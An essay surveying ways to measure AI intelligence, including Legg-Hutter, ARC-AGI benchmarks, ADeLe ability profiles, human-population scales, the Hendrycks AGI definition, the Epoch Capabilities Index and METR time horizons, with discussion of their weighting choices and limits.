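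Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective". They agree that such contrived machines are unnatural, but a natural one is hard to define. Markus Müller tried to derive a preferred machine from how easily machines can imitate each other, but the calculation had no solution. Requiring a short translation to some agreed machine still leaves the problem of choosing that machine.

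Requiring short translations between machines doesn't exclude the contrived ones. Suppose a machine makes AIXI obey a rule whenever AIXI expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. By Leike and Hutter's bound, that machine needs at most ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

### Chollet's measure of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different measure, based on how efficiently a system learns new skills instead of how well it performs. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a game, the one that needed ten attempts counts as more intelligent than the one that needed a million.

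Legg and Hutter disagree with part of this. Agents that learn quickly from their observations also do better under their formula, but Legg and Hutter don't think the amount of computing power an agent uses should count. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

Chollet published his paper with a test, which is now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The tasks involve no language and each has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help. People take about 30 seconds per task. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the tasks, but Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent in July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's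 *Claude Opus 5*. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests.

Practice may explain part of this progress. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC-AGI's colour code. The foundation suspects leading models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Such training could let a model score well without learning quickly, much as practice inflated the chimpanzee Ayumu's lead over untrained students.

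Efficiency also depends on which resource one counts. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives two results from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 per task. The company Poetiq scored 54 per cent at $30 per task with a program that made Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly. Opus 4.5 therefore solved far more puzzles per dollar.

### One model with two scores

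ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games that have no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to discover by experiment what the controls do and how to win. Players score better if they need fewer actions, and the foundation compares their efficiency with that of people who are also new to the game. People can solve all the games, but leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

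Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent depending on the harness, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. The foundation obtained the lower score with its Standard harness, which doesn't favour any developer. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the information available to the model as it plays.

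The 37-point gap is larger than Claude Opus 5's entire score in July, which was about 30 per cent. An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore describes a model together with its harness. In Legg and Hutter's terms, the same model with another harness is a different agent, because it chooses different actions. The Standard result is better for comparing models from different companies, while the higher result is more useful for learning what Astra can do with the right software around it.

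For both results, the foundation measures efficiency by counting only actions that affect the game, so a system can do any amount of computation between moves without losing points. The foundation calls this an "opinionated decision", since data, time, computing power and risk are also resources. A measure that included computing power might rank the same systems differently.

The choice of games also favours people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, says that every version of the test aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers leave out games that people can't solve. If they had chosen tasks that are easy for computers and hard for people, such as multiplying 40-digit numbers, AI would have led from the start. The early gap was evidence that AI systems were bad at learning unfamiliar games, but it did not show how far behind people they were overall.

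OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, but the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and even a perfect score on a set of small games would leave most human skills untested.

### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they conclude that nobody can turn it into a single number without arbitrary choices. One would have to divide everything a mind can do into types of task, weight each type and combine the results. If one model gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, another, about equally plausible, would give a very different figure.

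They add that people would look narrow by most other standards. Humans can't communicate with dolphins by echolocation or detect electric fields in water, and their plans would quickly fail in the deep sea. Judging people by a dolphin's tasks would be as unfair as calling a language model stupid because it fails in a desert without power.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore prefer to ask how similar a mind is to ours. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence". A dog is more familiar than an octopus, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. AI has no evolved body and neither of these needs.

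A strange intelligence can make mistakes that seem absurd to us. For example, an image classifier can completely mislabel a photograph after researchers make changes too slight for people to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which suggest that classifiers respond consistently to patterns in the image that people can't see. They disagree with critics who take these errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing, and compare the errors to optical illusions, which we don't treat as evidence that people lack general intelligence. By the same argument, a high IQ score alone doesn't show that an AI has broad abilities.

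They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which are far better than people at some things and clearly worse at others. Schneider puts current chatbots in this group. They are too versatile to count as narrow AI, but they would have to become worse at some tasks to pass for an ordinary person. She warns that people who don't expect superintelligence until AI behaves just like a human may be surprised when it arrives.

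*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) uses "savant" more narrowly, for any software that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, including even a pocket calculator. Chilson and Schwitzgebel caution that many autistic people object to the word because it reflects a stereotype about them.

### Ranking without a universal scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no set of weights is the only correct one, but some rankings don't depend on the exact weights. Suppose a third agent, C, earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.7 in the card game. C dominates both A and B, so it ranks above them whenever both environments have weights greater than zero.

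Dominance works only for a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's. For example, a computer could simulate a version of chess that rewards the loser, and a weak chess program would then outscore a strong one that still played to win. Most people would not care about that result, so they can leave such environments off the list.

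In Sotos's more practical example, a person who can use savant software is at least as capable as the same person without it in every domain, and more capable in a few. The person with the software therefore dominates the person alone, even though the software itself may not dominate anyone. Sotos argues that this makes people with such software a more urgent danger than superintelligence, especially in biotechnology.

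Rough agreement about weights can be enough to rank agents in other cases. A ranks above B unless the card game counts more than 1.25 times as much as the maze, so people who agree that the maze matters at least as much can rank A first without agreeing on exact weights. Different weights also tend to produce similar rankings when abilities are strongly correlated.

The lack of a universal scale also doesn't mean people will always remain better at something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that they will, because AI works so differently from a brain. Their forecast is reasonable, but a calculator also works nothing like a brain and is still better than people at every kind of sum. An AI could one day outperform people on every task in a long list, and it would then rank higher however the tasks were weighted.

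When the weights do matter, an index can be useful without being the only possible one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that a scientific definition of a vague everyday concept should be judged by whether it is exact, simple, useful for research, and close enough to the ordinary meaning, rather than as right or wrong.

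Statisticians similarly build a price index by weighting rent, food and fuel by what households spend on them. No basket of goods is right for everyone, since a pensioner's costs may rise faster than a student's, yet governments use such an index to adjust pensions because its weights suit that purpose. An employer could likewise weight tasks by the hours its staff work on them and use the result to choose between two AI systems. A firm that does different work could be equally right to choose the other system.

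## Ability profiles anchored to the human population

An employer who combines weighted scores into one number learns which AI system scored highest but not why. An ability profile shows why, but anyone who makes one has to work out which abilities each task requires. They also need a common unit to claim that a system is stronger at one ability than at another.

### Rating the questions

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that rates each test question on 18 kinds of demand, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven are abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding text. Five are areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences and everyday life. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer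 it.

In one famous test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look requires realising that she still believes the marble is in the basket. This question may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B" and three similar statements may rate 4 for logic and 0 for understanding other minds.

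A language model rated 16,108 questions by following written instructions, and Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against people's. AI systems then answered the questions, and each system received a level for each ability. According to *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the organisations involved, that level is the difficulty at which the system has a 50 per cent chance of success.

The profile can predict failures that an average would hide. Suppose a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same abilities. The system's average of 2.25 is above the question's average of 1.25, but the system will probably fail because the question requires level 4 on the second ability and the system has only level 2.

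Microsoft reports that such predictions are about 88 per cent accurate for models such as GPT-4o. This figure may be the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, rather than the share of predictions that came true. A chart by the ADeLe Team gives GPT-4o 0.88 on that measure, where random forecasts would score 0.5. The score was 0.85 for kinds of task that the forecasting program had not seen.

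The ratings also reveal problems with existing tests. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those they did measure. The two lists overlapped by at most 40 per cent, and for nine benchmarks they didn't overlap at all. This was a strict test, since a benchmark counted as measuring an ability only if it had enough questions at every level of difficulty.

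A test can also be hard without demanding much ability. If an examiner groups ten easy sums and gives credit only when all ten are right, a system that gets each sum right 95 per cent of the time will pass about 60 per cent of the time. ADeLe would rate the group of sums as longer than a single sum, but no more demanding in arithmetic.

### Levels as shares of humanity

A level 4 in logic and a level 4 in understanding other minds come from different instructions, so they need not be equally impressive. Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that each further level should cut the share of people who succeed to a tenth. Romero and colleagues tried to check this rule and replace it with a formula:

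L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and B is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. With B = 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, and one that 1 person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3.

Nobody has given a test to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues collected results from five sources.

| Source | People tested | Questions used | Average error in validation (percentage points) |
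|---|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 | 9 to 11 |
| TIMSS | Pupils aged about 9 to 10 and 13 to 14 | 300 | 12 to 16 |
| ICAR, a free reasoning test | About 240,000 people, with an average age of about 25 | 25 | 3 to 4 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British residents aged 40 to 69 | 13 | Not tested |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of Britain and the United States | 401 | Not tested |

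A language model then estimates what share of the world's population would answer a question correctly. One PISA question, for example, gives pupils a formula linking a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace, and they have to work out how fast a man with a pace of 0.8 metres walks. Only 19 per cent answered correctly. The language model receives the question, this result and a description of the pupils. It has to allow for differences in age, schooling and health, and for what people forget after leaving school. The question is at level 0.7 if the model estimates that 19 per cent of humanity would succeed, and at level 1.3 if it estimates 5 per cent.

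### Testing the extrapolation

To validate the method, Romero and colleagues gave several language models the results of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the result for everyone who took the test. The errors in the table are the average differences between these estimates and the actual results.

A simpler method is to assume that everyone does as well as the subgroup. On ICAR, this gives an average error of 7 percentage points, roughly twice that of the language models. On TIMSS, the error is 13 points, about the same as the language models'. The subgroup's unadjusted results also tracked the actual difficulty of the TIMSS questions better than the language models' estimates did, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.53 to 0.71.

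The accuracy of the estimates also varied by country. Their correlation with actual results was about 0.59 for a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 for one that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues attribute this to cultural distance from the text used to train the language models. They see it as a sign that the method fails predictably, but most people live outside the English-speaking countries where it works best.

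Estimating the world's results is also harder than the validation task, in which the subgroup was part of the group to be estimated. On ICAR, one language model's estimates for the world differed from the tested group's results by an average of 17 percentage points, and another's by 34. The two models' estimates of the same results must therefore have differed by at least 17 points on average.

Errors of this size matter most at the top of the scale, where machines are compared with exceptional people. If half of humanity can answer a question, an error of three percentage points barely changes its level. If only 1 person in 1,000 can, overestimating the share by three points lowers the level from 3 to 1.5. Many of the questions are also multiple-choice, and these can rarely establish a high level, because with four options a quarter of people will succeed by guessing, which corresponds to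 level 0.6.

### What a level is worth

Romero and colleagues used the estimates to calculate B for each ability. The last column shows the result of their formula at level 5, where the original rule of thumb gives 1 person in 100,000.

| Ability or demand | Estimated B | People who would succeed at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (the time a task takes) | 32 | 1 in 33 million |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 1.5 million |
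| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 13,500 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Reasoning about quantities | 1.7 | 1 in 16 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 1 in 10 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 3 |

A system at level 5 in both attention and spatial reasoning would therefore be extraordinary at one and unremarkable at the other, although its uncorrected profile would show both as equal.

These figures are rough, partly because there were few hard questions. Among the questions on understanding other minds, those rated higher even turned out to be easier. Romero and colleagues also left out every question that needed a picture, which may have removed the hardest spatial problems.

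They report that once the scales are comparable, current AI ranks higher relative to people on knowledge than on other abilities. They don't publish a table of AI levels, so readers can't tell how large the difference is. The finding is plausible because language models train on text about far more subjects than anyone could study.

Using the whole world as the reference group also makes "human level" easier to reach, because it includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge this but treat it as a choice of unit, like the metre. Once the scale is fixed, researchers can place educated adults on it and compare AI with them instead. This answers the objection when people name the comparison group, but not when a headline reads only "above human level".

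### Where the scale runs out

With 8 billion people, the rarest possible success is 1 in 8 billion, which puts the top of the scale at

L = log₁₀(8,000,000,000) ≈ 9.9

| People who succeed | Level with B = 10 | IQ with the same rarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 119 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 146 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 164 |
| 1 in 8 billion | 9.9 | 195 |

If nobody can solve a problem, p is zero and the formula gives infinity, whether the problem is slightly too hard for the best living mathematician or would take humanity a thousand years. The scale therefore can't measure how far above humanity a system is. Choosing another B changes the highest finite value, to about 6.6 for volume and 14 for knowledge, but that value still corresponds to a problem only one person can solve.

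In practice the limit is lower, because ADeLe's instructions currently put everything from level 5 upwards in one group. With B = 10, about 80,000 people in the world could succeed at level 5, and the levels don't distinguish among them.

Romero and colleagues treat the levels as a ratio scale, since level 0 means that everyone succeeds. But the levels, like IQ, express rarity rather than an amount of ability. One person in 100 succeeds on a level 2 question and one in 10,000 on a level 4 question, which does not make the level 4 question twice as hard in any ordinary sense.

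Zhou and colleagues designed their scales without an upper limit, so experts could write instructions for a level 12. The experts would have to judge how much harder it was than level 11, because the difference could not be measured from human results.

### A percentage of a well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues use a narrower reference, a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of results from human ability tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a system that earns all 100 counts as AGI.

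| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories. Developers can partly hide this weakness by giving a model a long record of earlier work to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" because it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require remembering days or weeks of work.

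The totals depend heavily on how the ten abilities are weighted. If only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted, GPT-5 would score 90 per cent and GPT-4 would score 45 per cent. If storing memories made up half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 32 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

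Any weighted sum also lets strengths make up for weaknesses, whatever the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but their total score adds up the scores for separate abilities. They warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes using a range of averages, some of which penalise uneven profiles. Two abilities at 90 and 10 per cent have an ordinary average of 50 per cent, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 30 per cent. GPT-5's geometric mean over all ten abilities would be zero, because it scores zero on one of them. That seems too harsh for a system that many people find useful, so choosing the type of average requires judgement, just as choosing the weights does.

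*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the ability to act independently without specifying whether performing when prompted is enough. A model that answers every question correctly but never starts a task on its own could therefore score 100.

The score has a much lower ceiling than Romero and colleagues' scale. A system earns at most 10 points for mathematics, whether it matches a well-educated adult or proves theorems that no mathematician has proved. The score can therefore show what a system lacks, but not where it is superhuman. The ceiling is still higher than "well-educated" suggests, because 100 points requires mastery of everything tested, which many graduates would not achieve.

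### Do AI abilities share a general factor?

One number could still summarise a profile well if systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest. Psychologists test this with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain the correlations between test results. In people, they usually find a general factor that affects performance on every test, along with narrower factors.

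Researchers who applied the method to language models found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors, which the ADeLe Team lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) used 12 tests and found a strong general factor that accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, and a weaker one that covered knowledge, reading and writing. Epoch AI found two factors in 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) compared 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variation.

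There is therefore good evidence that a general factor describes how language models differ on common benchmarks, but the factor is weaker evidence about what kind of mind they have.

The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis detects only abilities on which the test-takers differ. If every model lacks long-term memory, or every model has it, memory can't appear as a factor, however important it is. The structure of people's abilities is fairly stable, whereas developers replace the population of models every few months. The factors also depend on the choice of tests, and Epoch AI's were mostly about reasoning and mathematics.

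Models also differ in age and size much more than the people in a typical psychological study. Suppose that three generations of models average 20, 50 and 80 on both a law test and a chemistry test, with a standard deviation of 5 within each generation. Even if the two scores are unrelated within each generation, they will have a correlation of 0.96 when the generations are pooled. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged 4 to 16 because both increase with age.

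Hendrycks and colleagues cite research finding that models' abilities correlate strongly with the computing power used to train them. The number of parameters explains less. In an analysis described by *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), it accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in the general factor.

A larger model may also have been trained on more law and chemistry books, and so do better at both exams without being any better at learning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* raises the possibility that its general factor reflects such achievement rather than intelligence.

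Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still have an uneven ability profile, although the ADeLe Team considers these two beliefs inconsistent. Factor analysis describes the differences between models, but models can share an uneven profile. If every model scored 40 points lower on spatial tests, the correlations would stay the same.

A general factor among models can't show how AI compares with people. Romero and colleagues report that leading models score 85 to 88 per cent on a set of doctoral-level science questions on which experts average about 70. Yet in March 2026, leading systems scored below 1 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games, all of which people can solve. Even if the same models ranked highest on both tests, they would do much worse on the games than on the science questions, whereas a person would do better on the games.

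### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on these correlations to rank models that have never taken the same test. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks and uses the models that have taken several of them to estimate how hard each one is. Suppose model A scores 80 per cent on an easy benchmark and 30 on a hard one. Model B has taken only the hard one and scores 60, while model C has taken only the easy one and scores 80. B beats A and C only matches A, so B ranks above C despite its lower percentage.

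This lets Epoch AI follow progress for years, even after models reach full marks on the older benchmarks. GPT-5 has an index value of 150, and GPT-6 Astra has 167. Epoch AI calls a value on its own "an abstract number" and converts it into the expected score on each benchmark for a model at that level.

The 17-point gap is harder to interpret than the order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ because the size of a step in both depends on the statistical model. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its index value rises. Stretching the top half of the index and redrawing the curves to match would fit the same scores equally well. The post also says that people design benchmarks with current AI in mind, so an apparent acceleration may partly reflect the choice of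 tests.

The ADeLe Team also objects that a model's value on the index depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data, which keep changing. An ADeLe level avoids this problem because it depends only on the questions and the system's own answers. But the index is easier to keep up to date because it uses results that others have already published.

### Tasks measured in working hours

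METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on mostly software and research tasks, then had AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the system has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

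OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. It may finish a task that takes a person that long in a few minutes, and it will fail at some tasks that take a person much less time.

METR's time horizon measures an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. Hours are easier to understand than index points, and two hours are twice as long as one. METR estimated earlier that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and in January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. But a system with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as able, because a two-hour task may consist of two one-hour tasks or may need an idea that few people would have.

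The horizon also varies greatly between kinds of task. A note by METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. A system with a two-hour horizon in software might therefore manage only one to three minutes when it has to read a screen and click. The note estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. A single horizon is therefore one entry in a profile, a point the ADeLe Team also makes by comparing the horizon with their volume scale.

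By May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR fits a curve to the results and takes the horizon to be the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent. If a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, that point lies beyond most or all of the data.

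The set has few long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of these take people eight hours or more. Suppose that all 31 take 12 hours and that a system's odds of success halve each time task length doubles. If the system completes 22 of them, its odds are 22 to 9, and its horizon is 12 × 22/9, or about 29 hours. Completing three more would raise the horizon to 50 hours.

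The human times are uncertain too. In another note, METR (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in them could shorten the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. The errors probably make the fitted curve too flat, so it crosses 50 per cent at too long a task time.

METR could add longer tasks, but to time a month-long task, it would have to pay several experts for about a month each, because people work at different speeds. Even with unlimited money, METR couldn't assign a human working time to a task that no person can complete.
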